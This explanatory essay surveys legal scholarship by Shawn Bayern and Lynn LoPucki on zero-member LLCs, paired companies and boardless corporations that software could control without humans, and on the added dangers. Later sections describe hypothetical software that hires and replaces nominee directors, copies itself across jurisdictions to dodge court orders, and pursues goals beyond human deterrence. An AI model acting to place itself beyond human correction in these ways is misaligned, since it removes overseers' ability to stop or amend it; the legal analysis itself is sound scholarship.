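# Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki on companies without members and software as a legal person

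## What an LLC is and how Bayern proposed to let software run one

A computer program cannot own a house or sign a contract. American law treats a program as property, and when it sends an offer or takes a payment, whoever is using it bears the legal consequences. A company, however, can own a house. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University who first studied computer science, has argued since 2014 that American statutes already let people set up a company that has no owners and acts as a program directs. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, agreed in 2018 that software can lawfully control a company, but doubted Bayern's main method of arranging this and thought such control dangerous and nearly impossible to undo.

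In his 2021 book *Autonomous Organizations*, Bayern writes that if you asked a hundred lawyers whether a robot can buy a house, probably all of them would say no. They would be formally right, because the title to a house cannot be in a robot's name. Bayern's argument is about what a robot can achieve in practice, and it depends on a narrow idea of what a legal person is.

According to Kurki's *Legal Personhood*, lawyers most often define legal persons as beings that hold, or could hold, rights or duties. Humans and companies both qualify. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, uses the term in a thin sense, to mean anything that can perform basic legal functions, such as owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. The more technical version comes from Wesley Hohfeld, a jurist who in 1917 classified the relations that law can create between parties. Under this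 version, a legal person is anything that can stand in even one of those relations, by having a right, a duty or a power. It does not need a mind or all the rights that humans have.

### The company form

A limited liability company, or LLC, is a type of American company formed by filing papers with a state. Its owners are called members. A member may be a human or another company, and one member is enough. "Limited liability" means that members do not owe the company's debts merely because they are members, though a member who carelessly injures someone is still personally liable for the injury. In the simplest type, the member-managed LLC, the members run the business themselves, without a board of directors.

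Most of an LLC's internal rules come from its operating agreement, the private contract that sets out how the company runs and who or what makes its decisions. The model statute's definition, which the State Bar of Arizona (2024) presents alongside Arizona's own, covers oral and implied agreements, as well as one made by a sole member with no other party.

Statutes fill in whatever the agreement leaves out. Some statutory rules are defaults, which the parties can change by agreement, and others are mandatory. The difference matters most when a company closes. An LLC begins to close when it is dissolved. It then winds up, which means it settles its affairs, pays its creditors and sells what it owns. Winding up sometimes takes years, and the company still exists and can be sued during that time.

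The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA) is a model statute. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* counts more than twenty states whose LLC laws build on it. Under RULLCA, an LLC dissolves after ninety consecutive days without a member. Such gaps can arise innocently. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) imagines a family company whose last surviving parent dies and whose operating agreement gives the children thirty days to become members. The company may have no members during those thirty days.

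RULLCA also lists rules that no operating agreement can change. The list includes members' right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud or oppression, but not the ninety-day limit, so Bayern concludes that the limit is only a default rule that an operating agreement can remove.

### The four steps

Bayern's 2019 essay contains the clearest version of the technique:

1. A founder forms a member-managed LLC and becomes its only member.
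2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment that the software needs, and any intellectual property that would restrict its use.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The first step creates a legal person. Nobody now disputes that one human can do this alone, although an earlier generation of lawyers thought the one-person company was the product of a loophole. The second step ties the company's acts to the software's output. The software is still not independent, because the sole member can rewrite the operating agreement at any time. Transferring the equipment to the company removes another form of control, because a founder who still owned the server or the copyright could shut the business down regardless of the agreement. The transfer also makes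 the arrangement oddly circular, since the company owns the program that makes its decisions.

Only the fourth step, the founder's departure, removes the last person with the power to amend the agreement, leaving a zero-member LLC. Critics have mostly objected to this step, arguing that courts would not let a company outlive its last member. Bayern keeps a fallback in which two LLCs each become the other's only member.

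The second step needs more explanation than the others, because it has a contract hand a company's decisions to software, which the law does not recognize as an actor. Bayern argues that this can work because contracts routinely attach legal consequences to outside facts. An electricity meter sends a reading over a mobile signal, a computer turns the reading into a bill, and the customer owes the money even though no human looked at either. Software sometimes calculates business owners' pay using formulas that no human in the firm follows in detail. In these cases the agreement creates the obligation, and the machine supplies a fact that the agreement refers to.

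An operating agreement can treat any output of a program as a decision of the LLC. If the program's log shows an order for forty cases of soda, then the LLC has decided to order them. Bayern's one condition is that the state of the program be "verifiable", a term from the economics of contracts meaning that the people concerned can prove to a court what the state was. A judge does not have to understand how the program arrived at that state, so the arrangement works the same way for a simple script and a very capable AI system.

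The condition is weaker than a test of intelligence, but the drafter still has to specify which copy of the program counts, which of its outputs are decisions and what proves them, or a judge will have to settle those points later. Lauren Scholz, a colleague of Bayern's, has argued that a contract deferring to an algorithm may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements than this one, and that the drafter can make it as definite as necessary. That seems right for a vending business. The more open-ended the software's task, the more his reply depends on courts' willingness to enforce vague agreements.

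### A network of vending machines

Bayern's 2014 essay gives the example of a network of vending machines that software operates. The example relies on Bitcoin, a digital currency that anyone with the right cryptographic key can spend without a bank. A program can't open a bank account in its own right because banks have to check who their customers are, but it can hold a key. It could collect payments from customers, offer a fee to anyone willing to install or restock a machine, check that the job was complete and send the money. Restocking would be another input to production that the software buys, like disk space.

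All of this could work without a company. But a supplier who delivers the soda and isn't paid would have no obvious party to sue, except perhaps the system's designer, who may be hard to find.

Once the four steps are in place, the LLC owns the machines, the soda and the bitcoins. A worker who accepts a restocking job has a binding contract with the LLC. The software is no more a party to that contract than a cash register is to a sale. The worker need not know about this arrangement, since an LLC does not have to show its operating agreement to the people it deals with. A worker who isn't paid can sue the LLC, as can a customer hurt by a falling machine. The customer may also have a claim against the designer, because an LLC does not protect individuals from liability for their own negligence.

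The 2014 proposal uses Bitcoin to let software control money in practice and an LLC to provide a legal owner. Once the LLC exists, Bitcoin is convenient but not necessary, because a company can have a bank account.

LLC statutes typically require a company to keep an address in the state and an agent who accepts court papers, so the unpaid worker can begin a case even if no human runs the company. In 2014 Bayern thought software probably could not yet work out how to respond to those papers, and suggested that courts could send digitally signed notices, which a program could authenticate and answer by hiring a lawyer. By 2019 Bayern had a simpler arrangement, in which the founder puts a lawyer on retainer at the start with power only to respond to lawsuits.

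If nobody answers, the court can give the worker a default judgment without hearing the other side. Bayern accepts that a company with no means of responding would be exposed to "arbitrary default judgments". The worker then has to collect. Vending machines are easy to find and seize, but bitcoins are harder because the worker needs the keys. Bayern considers that problem for software with no company around it, and suggests getting into the computer that runs the software and taking the keys.

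Bayern guessed at two reasons people would build a profitable business and then walk away from it. Some would do it for the technical challenge, and others because they wanted a service priced at cost, much as customers set up cooperative grocery stores.

### From one essay to four legal systems

The idea of an ownerless company is older than Bitcoin. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that buys back all its shares and so owns itself. In a 2014 essay, Bayern added Bitcoin and an LLC statute to the idea, and presented his legal analysis as exploratory.

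A year later, Bayern (2015) set out the general theory in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*. He argued that agreements are "isomorphic with algorithms", meaning that they share a structure, so an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any discernible state of a process. The technique requires only that a contract can adopt a program's output, whether or not every contract resembles a program.

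A version for European readers, Bayern (2016), appeared under the same title. Its notes help explain why Bayern chose the LLC. The model statute for ordinary corporations requires directors to be human. It lets shareholders agree to do without a board, but has no similar provision for doing without shareholders. A general partnership needs at least two parties to form, while an LLC needs only one.

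Daniel Häusermann of the University of St. Gallen tested the idea against Swiss law in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*. In 2017 he, Bayern, Burri and colleagues named Bayern's theory the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle" in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* and applied it to German, Swiss and UK law. German scholars have debated the memberless company since 1915. The prevailing opinion accepts one only for a transitional period before it dissolves, and its directors must be human throughout. A Swiss foundation never has members, but it must have a board of human trustees and operates under permanent government oversight. In the United Kingdom a company needs at least one human director, but two companies can form a limited liability partnership and agree to treat a program's acts as the partnership's own.

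None of the three lets the humans leave as cleanly as Bayern thinks the American LLC does, so the claim that a company can run with nobody in charge rests mainly on American statutes. A 2016 Oxford Law Blogs post on the same subject left open how far a country such as Germany would tolerate an American LLC of this kind on its territory. In the 2017 paper, Bayern and his colleagues were also more guarded about the United States than Bayern is when writing alone. They conceded that state LLC statutes often do not permit or envision such an entity and described the outcome as "potentially" a perpetual company, whereas two years later Bayern defended the reading as simply correct.

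### What Bayern leaves out

The claim does not extend to constitutional rights, such as free speech, which Bayern puts outside the scope of the 2021 book. The 2017 paper discussed the question without settling it. Courts might grant such rights to any legal entity, deny them where no humans act through the entity, or allow a right to property while refusing a right to influence elections.

Bayern does not say that software is conscious or deserves anything. The technique would work as well for an animal if a court could verify the relevant state. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he says that even the simplest software can have a role in the legal system.

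A zero-member LLC would still be subject to outside regulation. A vending company without members would need the same permits as other vending companies, and the state could bring proceedings to dissolve it.

### LoPucki's algorithmic entity

LoPucki came to the subject from company and bankruptcy law. An earlier book, *Courting Failure* (2005), is about American bankruptcy courts competing to attract large cases. LoPucki has written similarly about charter competition, in which governments compete for the fees from companies that form under their law.

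*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) defines an algorithmic entity as a legal entity that an algorithm controls, where control means making the entity's decisions "without human participation". A human may have written the program and chosen its goals, as long as that human can no longer modify it. Humans may also work for the entity, stocking its machines or appearing in court on its behalf. A charity with no members does not qualify if a human board makes its decisions.

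This definition depends on who makes the company's decisions, not on whether it has members. A founder who resigns from the LLC but keeps the means to change the software leaves a zero-member LLC that is not an algorithmic entity. A company with a member on its books may still be an algorithmic entity if that member has no say in its decisions. LoPucki can therefore doubt that American law permits the zero-member LLC and still believe that algorithmic entities are lawful.

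Bayern's proposal raises three questions. Does the law allow a company with no human in control? If so, does removing the humans make software more dangerous than it would be as someone's property? And if it does, could legislatures prevent this?

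## Whether the law allows a company with no human in control

Bayern's fourth step leaves an LLC with no members, and the rules on dissolution determine how long it can stay that way. He relies mainly on two rules, one in RULLCA and one in New York's LLC statute. The New York rule supports his argument less than he suggests in his summary.

### When the last member leaves

RULLCA's ninety-day limit has an exception, which Utah Code's *Events causing dissolution* (2024) sets out in Utah's version of the act. The LLC avoids dissolution if the people who hold most of the rights to its payouts agree to admit a particular person as a member, and that person joins. RULLCA calls these people transferees. They can receive money from the company but have no vote in running it. A member who resigns normally becomes a transferee, so a founder who wants to rule out returning as a member this way would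 have to give up the payouts as well as the membership.

If the ninety-day limit were mandatory, software could run a memberless company for only three months before winding up began. If the limit is a default rule, the operating agreement can extend it to a thousand years or remove it. Besides the list of mandatory rules, Bayern cites the official comment to RULLCA's 2013 revision, which classifies every cause of dissolution in the section as a default except dissolution by a court or by the state's filing office. This is good evidence that the parties can change the period, but weaker evidence that the drafters meant to allow a company that never has members again.

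Only a member can use the protected right to ask a court for dissolution, so a zero-member LLC has nobody who can apply. The founder would therefore disable a mandatory rule by deleting a default one, and a judge could use that as a reason to reject Bayern's reading.

In New York, by contrast, an LLC dissolves "at any time there are no members", according to the New York State Senate's *Section 701 Dissolution* (2014). It avoids dissolution if, within 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", the last member's legal representative agrees in writing to continue the company and admit a new member, either the representative or someone to whom the representative has passed the interest. The new membership takes effect from the moment the old one ended, so on paper the company was never without a member.

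In a 2019 post, Bayern wrote that New York's LLC statute explicitly permits an LLC with no members to exist for 180 days or any other period the agreement sets. He quoted the words about the period but not the condition attached to them, which makes the period a deadline for a successor to step in. An agreement that extended the period to a century would give humans that long to return. The section also contains the phrase "unless otherwise provided in the operating agreement", but the phrase is attached to the provision for a successor to rescue the company, and it is unclear whether an agreement can use it to prevent dissolution itself. Bayern's reading is possible, but it is much harder to draw from New York's text than from RULLCA's.

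### Scherer's objections

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, attacked the zero-member LLC in three blog posts in May and June 2017 and then in a law review article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018). Bayern's 2019 essay is largely a reply to him.

Scherer first argued from New York's definition of an LLC as an unincorporated organization "of one or more persons". In his view, "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". Bayern answers that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the section on dissolution provides such a context. He also argues that definitions should not override the operative parts of a statute, which state what happens and when. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes including RULLCA, has told its drafters since 1953 to keep substantive rules out of definitions.

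Partnership lawyers have had the same argument. The uniform partnership act defines a partnership as an association of two or more persons, and in a 2012 exchange Robert Hillman argued that a partnership must therefore dissolve when only one partner is left. Donald Weidner, who had been the act's reporter, replied that this reading turned the definition into an extra dissolution rule, even though the act already had three articles on how partnerships break up.

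Bayern's argument is generally stronger, and most LLC statutes do not define an LLC as having members. In New York, though, his answer works only if the dissolution section provides for companies without members. Because a successor's membership is backdated so that there is no gap in membership, Scherer can argue that the section prevents memberless companies rather than providing for them.

Scherer also argued that an LLC needs someone to manage it. RULLCA describes LLCs as either member-managed or manager-managed, which seems to imply that an LLC must have members or managers. Bayern replies that RULLCA defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed, so every LLC falls into one category or the other, even one with no members or managers.

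Scherer pointed to a provision of New York law that refers to a manager as "him or her", and took it as a sign that the legislature expected humans to have ultimate control. This is his weakest argument, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, and Bayern finds statutes in Florida and Illinois that use "his or her" for parties that may be companies.

Bayern's strongest evidence is that some legislatures have addressed memberless LLCs directly. Virginia's statute covers an LLC "that has no members as of the commencement of its existence", and sets no default time limit for finding a new member after the last one leaves. North Carolina removed its requirement that an LLC have at least one initial member. Minnesota's statute allows for an operating agreement that exists before the company has any members. The 2006 text of RULLCA lets founders file papers for a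 company that has no members when they file, and one of its drafters has described the debate that led to this provision.

These provisions are meant for "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one. Bayern concedes that an unused shelf company is different from one doing business under a program's control. The provisions show that American law can recognize an LLC without members, but not that such an LLC can do business indefinitely.

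Bayern argues that even if Scherer is right that the founder's departure triggers dissolution, the company would still exist. Scherer quoted a 1934 New York decision that described dissolution as a company's "utter extinction". Bayern points out that the state's highest court reversed that decision the next year, holding that a dissolved company retains enough legal existence to defend its right to exist. Under modern statutes, a dissolved company can also bring new lawsuits, and people who aren't members can wind it up. Bayern concludes that software could control even a dissolved company.

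Under RULLCA, a dissolved company continues only to wind up its affairs, and may keep its business going for "a reasonable time". It could sell its vending machines, for example, but could not keep adding new ones for decades. The last member's legal representative may also take charge of the winding up, which would put a human back in control.

### The robot's house

Bayern thinks a simpler objection lies behind these technical points, that the result is too absurd for a court to accept. He responds by asking how the question would ever reach a court. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbors discover that a robot controls the LLC. They sue, arguing that the founder could not lawfully leave the LLC without members.

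Bayern asks what the court would then do. It would be strange to return the house to the seller and let the seller keep the $350,000. The state also has no obvious reason to seize the house and auction it. The neighbors have lost nothing that the law protects, so they may have no right to sue. If the LLC ran an online service instead, a court might face millions of completed transactions.

The example shows that courts would be reluctant to undo past deals, but dissolving the LLC would not require that. The earlier sale would stand, the LLC would sell the house and pay its debts, and the remaining money would go to whoever had a right to it. If the founder had kept a right to payouts, it would go to the founder or the founder's heirs.

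The heirs would be much more likely than the neighbors to mount a successful challenge. They would have a financial reason to argue that the company dissolved ninety days after the founder left, and their claim would be of an ordinary kind. Bayern uses neighbors as his example, which makes the challenge look harder to bring than it might be.

He has two further replies to the charge of absurdity. First, legislatures are already inviting software into company governance. A Vermont statute allows LLCs to provide for their governance "in whole or in part" through a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that many computers maintain. Second, removing human discretion can serve human ends. A group might endow a company to pay a grant to anyone who produces a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, and might want to prevent its own members from interfering. Such a company resembles a charity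 with very rigid rules.

### Two companies that own each other

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki calls Bayern's claim that LLCs can exist without members "questionable" under both New York's statute and the uniform act, citing Scherer's posts. LoPucki does not try to settle the dispute. He accepts a different structure, which he names a "dyad" and which Bayern had described in a footnote to his 2015 article.

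A founder forms two LLCs, A and B, with matching operating agreements that put the same software in control. A admits B as a member, and B admits A. The founder then resigns from both, leaving each company as the other's only member. Neither company is memberless, so the ninety-day period for memberless companies never starts. The usual definition of a member does not require a human anywhere in the chain of ownership.

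Older corporate law was stricter about such circular arrangements. Delaware, for example, bars a corporation's subsidiary from voting the parent's shares, because directors could otherwise use the corporation's own money to keep themselves in office. Bayern notes that LLC statutes typically have no such rule, and that the arrangement works even if neither company votes. He also reads one of Scherer's 2017 posts as accepting that such workarounds would succeed. In that post, Scherer wrote that he saw nothing in the law that would "obviously prevent or even discourage" such a setup.

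The pair also differs from a zero-member LLC, which has no member left to amend its operating agreement. B, as A's sole member, can ordinarily amend A's agreement, and B does whatever the software determines. The software can therefore change the terms under which it operates, unless the founder has blocked amendments.

LoPucki concludes that algorithmic entities are "probably possible" under the LLC statutes of all or nearly all American jurisdictions. The pair of companies is certainly safer than the zero-member LLC under the wording of the statutes, but it is less clear that it is safer before a judge who considers their purpose. A court that refused to let a company outlive its last human member because businesses must have humans behind them would have the same reason to refuse two companies with no one behind either. Accepting the pair while doubting the zero-member LLC makes sense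 only if courts will apply the membership rule literally.

### Members who cannot act

Bayern's second fallback keeps human members but takes away their power. He imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen more or less at random and paid a small sum to join. The operating agreement puts software in charge and requires 990 members to agree to any business decision or amendment. Twenty members accept another small payment to vote no on everything, though eleven would be enough. That leaves at most 980 votes in favor, so no proposal can pass.

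A more cooperative version needs only four people, all of whom want the software to be independent. They require unanimous consent for any interference, and promise one another in separate contracts not to interfere or ask for dissolution. RULLCA also allows an operating agreement to make amendments depend on an outsider's approval or on a condition being met, so the agreement can restrict a sole member too.

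Members can still ask a court to dissolve an LLC when running the company under its operating agreement is no longer practicable. Bayern observes that courts rarely grant this remedy. A New York appeals court limited it to companies that cannot operate effectively under their agreements to achieve their purpose. An LLC whose members are deadlocked while its software sells soda as planned would probably not qualify.

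This route is the easiest to defend, because lawyers already write supermajority rules and voting agreements into ordinary companies. It also makes it easiest for humans to regain control, because any one of the thousand members could still apply to a court if the company was breaking the law or its managers were committing fraud. The company could still count as algorithmic under LoPucki's definition, because the members have no say in business decisions.

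Bayern adds that organizers could lie by naming a member who does not exist or misdescribing a private operating agreement. Such a lie may be hard to detect, but it does not show that the law allows a company with no human in control.

### Corporations and partnerships

In 2015 Bayern thought the technique was limited to LLCs and similar forms. He wrote that it was "impossible to create an autonomous corporation" because directors must be human. LoPucki disagrees. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts a board in charge of every corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the corporation's certificate of incorporation. LoPucki, like other scholars he cites, reads this as a default rule, which would let a corporation have no board and therefore no human directors.

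LoPucki tested the reading by forming BA 230 Corporation. Under its certificate, BA 230 LLC would manage the company in place of a board. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter.

LoPucki then designs a corporate version of the pair, in which a parent corporation and a subsidiary manage each other. The subsidiary issues all its shares to the parent, the parent issues none, and neither has a board. Delaware requires annual shareholder meetings to elect directors, but failing to hold one does not dissolve a corporation. The law also bars a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, but this parent has no shares to vote, and the subsidiary controls it through a management clause. The parent can't do anything that needs its shareholders' approval, but its only jobs are to manage the subsidiary and vote the subsidiary's shares. If another company wants proof that the subsidiary may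 sell its assets, the subsidiary's lawyers can produce a written consent from the parent.

LoPucki guards more carefully than Bayern against a founder who later tries to take back control. Some courts have held that the people who start a corporation can own it even if it never issues shares. The founder or an heir could use that rule to claim ownership of the parent company and remove the software. LoPucki proposes that another company act as founder, set everything up, renounce any ownership and then dissolve, so that nobody remains to make the claim.

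Similar methods work for other types of business entity. According to the official comment to the model corporation statute, a sole shareholder can make the agreement to do without a board. That shareholder can be a company the software controls. A limited partnership needs a general partner to manage it and a limited partner, who mainly invests. Both can be companies. Two companies can also form a general partnership and agree that software will make its decisions.

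BA 230's charter shows that Delaware's filing office did not stop a corporation from naming an LLC in place of a board. The rest of the argument needs stronger evidence than this. A filing office does not rule on every clause in the documents it accepts, so a court could still reject the clause if somebody challenged it. The charter does not show that a court would uphold the clause, especially if no human controlled the LLC.

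Rhee takes the opposite view of corporations in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, writing that current law requires corporate managers to be natural persons but allows legal persons to manage other kinds of firm. The dispute is over whether section 141(a) lets a certificate of incorporation remove the human requirement along with the board. A ruling for Rhee would invalidate LoPucki's corporate structures but would not affect the LLC pair, since LLCs can have companies as managers.

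Even a human board might not provide human control. LoPucki describes a trade in "nominee" directors, who sign contracts to follow a client's instructions and resign on request. Journalists found two people who had each been listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies. Software that owned a corporation's voting shares through another company could hire such people and replace any who disobeyed. LoPucki acknowledges that directors who act this way break their legal duty to put the corporation's interests first. A requirement for human directors may therefore do little to keep humans in control, but the use of nominees does not make this kind of control by software lawful.

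### What courts have had to decide

Federal judge Richard Boulware considered memberless LLCs in *Hellerstein v. Desert Lifestyles* (2018), a case that did not involve software. He had to determine a California LLC's citizenship because federal courts can hear some disputes only if the parties are citizens of different states. He found that California's version of RULLCA has no procedure, express or implied, for creating an LLC without members.

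*The Memberless LLC And Diversity*, a commentary on the ruling, at first leans toward disagreeing with it, because California treats an LLC as formed once the state has filed its articles. It then finds some support for the judge in provisions that refer to an LLC having one member, or more than one, "upon formation". At least in California, the ruling weakens Bayern's claim that statutes of this family allow a company to start without members. It does not defeat his four steps, which begin with a member. The judge observed that an LLC may be dissolved after losing its members, which leaves open whether an operating agreement can prevent the dissolution.

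Some lawyers have since explored a more direct route. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a student clinic that considered whether an AI could itself be the managing member of a Wyoming LLC or hold a membership interest. Members must be legal persons, so this route would require the AI to be one. Bayern's scheme doesn't require that, because the software never becomes a member. A law that only denies personhood to AI may therefore not prevent his scheme, in which the legal person is the LLC. Idaho and Utah have both passed laws against AI personhood, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*.

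Bayern needs only one state's courts to agree with him, because other states generally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the place where it was formed. He writes that he would gladly abandon a literal reading of the statutes if it led "even to bad results, much less absurd ones", and complains that Scherer never identifies any real harm. By that standard, a court must consider what zero-member LLCs might do before deciding whether they are lawful.

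## Whether removing humans from control adds danger

Bayern argues that the law should let people experiment with memberless companies run by software, because such companies add little to what software can already do. A willing human or ordinary company can sign the contracts a program selects, hold title to its equipment and sue when its output calls for a lawsuit, which gives the program most of the practical abilities of a legal person. In passages from the 2015 article that LoPucki quotes, Bayern sees "few systematic downsides" and finds the alternatives worse, because legislation would be too slow and refusing all recognition would be too restrictive.

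According to a note in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, a robot's collaborator can be "a passive, existing legal person" that merely consents, or even just doesn't object.

A memberless company adds little danger compared with a company that has only nominal members. But LoPucki's definition already counts that second company as an algorithmic entity. The comparison shows that the memberless company is no worse, but not that either is safe. To conclude that the law should allow experiments, Bayern also needs to show that what software already does through passive collaborators is acceptable.

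The memberless company adds more danger if the alternative is a human collaborator who pays attention, because that person can stop signing. The founder of a memberless LLC consents once, at the launch, and can't withdraw that consent later. Bayern compares legal personhood to fire, because anyone who has it can pass it on. Software in control of one company can form another and put a second program in charge of it, so one human willing to set up the first company could be enough for any number of later ones.

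### What founders and customers would gain

Bayern wrote in 2014 that it was too early for definite opinions on whether such companies are desirable, but he suggested some benefits. A network of vending machines might charge less if it didn't have to make a profit, and an algorithm might sometimes run it better than "the passions of a business-school graduate". Bayern suggested thinking of the business as a not-for-profit organization that needs very little human oversight. But the lower prices would come from having no owner to pay, so a charity or cooperative with human managers can offer them too.

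Other benefits do depend on removing the managers. Bayern and colleagues imagine a founder who wants to preserve data forever, as the Internet Archive tries to do, but doesn't trust individual people to keep to the mission. The founder gives money to a company run by software. Bayern and colleagues take no position on whether this would be good for society. Bayern's own example, a company that pays for mathematical proofs and whose members can't interfere with it, has the same attraction.

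These examples weaken Bayern's claim that removing the humans adds little. The archive's founder could already have software choose what to store and have a human pay the bills. The memberless company adds an assurance that no human will later change the plan. If that assurance is valuable when the plan is good, it is a drawback when the plan is bad or becomes outdated. Bayern is right that the software gains few new legal abilities, but now nobody inside the company can take them away.

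### Fraud and the dead hand

An ownerless company could be a convenient place to hide money from creditors. Courts can remedy some abuses of this kind by piercing the veil, which means disregarding the company's separate existence and making the people behind it pay. In his notes, Bayern cites this doctrine along with the expectation, in an official comment on nonprofit associations, that there will be fewer such cases where members aren't hoping for financial gain. The comparison works only for a company that really benefits nobody in particular. If a company sends its surplus to its founder instead, creditors at least have someone to pursue.

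Bayern's 2014 essay also proposes a bargain with the state. The software's designers would get the legal structure they want, and in return the company would pay an annual fee, provide a digital way to receive court papers, and either satisfy any judgments against it or stop operating. He points out that states already treat LLCs almost this way. Victims of software that trades without a company have much less recourse, so if the designer would have released the program anyway, the LLC makes the public safer.

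"Dead-hand control" is lawyers' term for the power of dead people to dictate how others use property. The law has long tolerated some of it, such as trusts that care for a dead person's pet. A company whose rules nobody can change makes this control a bigger problem. In the preface to the 2021 book, Bayern accepts that such companies raise new questions about the dead hand, and about what courts should do when, after decades or centuries, an operating agreement no longer suits the circumstances.

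Whether the software is useful or dangerous depends on its instructions. LoPucki imagines founders with worse motives than the archivist's. They might leave their fortunes to software to manipulate their descendants in ways that inheritance law forbids, or to promote their racial prejudices after death. He also sees the appeal for philanthropists, because charities often fail to carry out donors' instructions.

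### Why anyone would launch one

LoPucki lists five motives for launching an algorithmic entity:

- terrorism, including raising money for it
- benefits to the founder or a cause, such as payments, favorable reviews or the harassment of opponents
- some larger effect on the world, charitable or malicious
- curiosity
- avoiding liability

LoPucki concludes that people will certainly launch such entities once the hardware and software are available. Curiosity is the best-supported motive, because people have put time and money into computer viruses that earned them nothing. When LoPucki wrote, cost was still an obstacle to complex businesses. He estimated that a computer able to run a modified copy of Watson, IBM's question-answering system, might cost $500,000 to $1 million, and expected the price to fall. It has since fallen so far that it would stop few founders.

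Acting on the last motive, a founder might give software a general goal, such as making as much money as possible, transfer the software to a company and give up control. If the software later directs a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended the crime, and may have to settle for a lesser charge of launching the software recklessly. LoPucki reports that most commentators expect a substantial class of cases in which nobody who launched the software is responsible for what it did. They call this the "accountability gap".

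In 2014 Bayern took the partly reassuring position that an LLC doesn't protect a negligent designer from liability. But he observed that this gives a selfish developer little reason to form one, and suggested that future statutes might encourage developers to do so by shielding them from liability for what their software does. That would give more victims a company to sue, but it would also strengthen one of LoPucki's five motives, and it would leave victims worse off if the company had no money.

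### What a company gives software

LoPucki separates the danger added by the company from the danger added by excluding humans. To show the first, he imagines a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom. The program may be able to commit the crime and collect the ransom in bitcoin without a company. But without one it can't rent an office, open a bank account, deal with legitimate businesses or sue anyone who cheats it, because all of these require a legal identity.

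The program could invent a human identity, but that would involve fraud, and someone might discover at any time that the person doesn't exist. Business partners would also expect to meet the same human more than once. Forming a company, by contrast, is lawful, and a company can send a different representative to each meeting without surprising anyone. Over time it can also build the credibility that other businesses look for, and raise money in capital markets.

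These advantages all come from the company form. A company controlled by a human criminal offers them too, which is why money launderers use companies. The argument therefore isn't an answer to Bayern's point that software with a willing collaborator can already use an identity. It is stronger for software that has no collaborator, or whose collaborator would withdraw on learning what the software was doing.

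A legal identity also makes it easier to take legal action against software, because victims can sue the company and the state can revoke its charter. This helps less if officials can't find out that software is in control, and LoPucki doubts that they can.

### Ruthlessness

LoPucki replies to Bayern mainly by arguing that a company controlled by software would be more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy than one controlled by a human who uses software.

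On ruthlessness, he argues that software will lack sympathy "unless explicitly or implicitly programmed" to have it. It may understand that a plan will hurt people and still be indifferent. Almost any human controller would refuse to do some things, so the software has more options.

The software's indifference comes from its goals, so it would be there whether or not the company had members. A human member could stop a plan that the software had already chosen, which is valuable if the member is watching and would object to harm that the software would cause. A passive member isn't watching, and a terrorist who founds a company would permit more harm than most software would cause. LoPucki's exception for programmed sympathy also matters more now than it did in 2018, because developers train AI systems to refuse many harmful requests, but a founder with bad intentions would look for a system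 without that training.

In his introduction, LoPucki cites a survey of 170 AI experts, who on average put the chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at 31%. That estimate is a reason to worry about what capable software might do, but it concerns AI in general, so it is little evidence of how much danger is added when a company loses its last member.

### Deterrence

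Removing the human controller matters most for deterrence. Governments can threaten to jail a person who controls a company, and friends and relatives can shame them. Someone who plans a coup or a bombing also risks being killed. LoPucki argues that an algorithmic entity making the same decision risks only the resources it spends. It may value its own survival only as a means to its goal. He cites the example of an AI whose best strategy for producing widgets might be to commission a factory and then destroy itself.

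He adds that deterring such an entity from its goals is impossible, "as distinguished from particular means of achieving them". That exception is large, because most law tries to change how people pursue their goals. A fine that makes unlicensed vending unprofitable should work on software that is trying to earn money, perhaps better than on a stubborn human owner, if the software predicts the fine and the state can collect it. A fine would have no effect on software that had spent all its money on one attack.

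The humans who work for the company can also still go to prison. LoPucki mentions a proposal for software that would match assassins with customers. The assassins and customers could be imprisoned even though the software could not. But police could no longer end the business by arresting the person who runs it, and would have to keep arresting the people it hires. That is a real loss, and Bayern's collaborator argument addresses it only if the collaborator is already beyond the reach of the law.

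### Copying

LoPucki writes that forming a company can take as little as an hour and cost as little as $70, although his sources show that Delaware charges $1,000 for the one-hour service. Copying a program is even easier. An algorithmic entity could form a copy of itself in another country and dissolve the original, or keep copies in three places so that a court order against one would not affect the others. Copies might also cooperate without an agreement, because each could predict what the others would do by examining its own code.

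A human with several companies has a harder time. Hiring someone to run each one is slow and risky, because people differ. If the same person runs them all, a court may treat them as a single business.

Copying these companies is easy mostly because they run on software and are cheap to form. A human owner can also copy a program and form ten LLCs in an afternoon. But a human controller can't be copied, so this part of LoPucki's claim does depend on the human's absence. He is less persuasive about the courts. If one person's control of ten companies is a reason to disregard their separateness, a judge might treat one program's control of ten companies the same way. Ten copies also have to divide the money that one had, and identical programs will predict each other badly once they have received different information.

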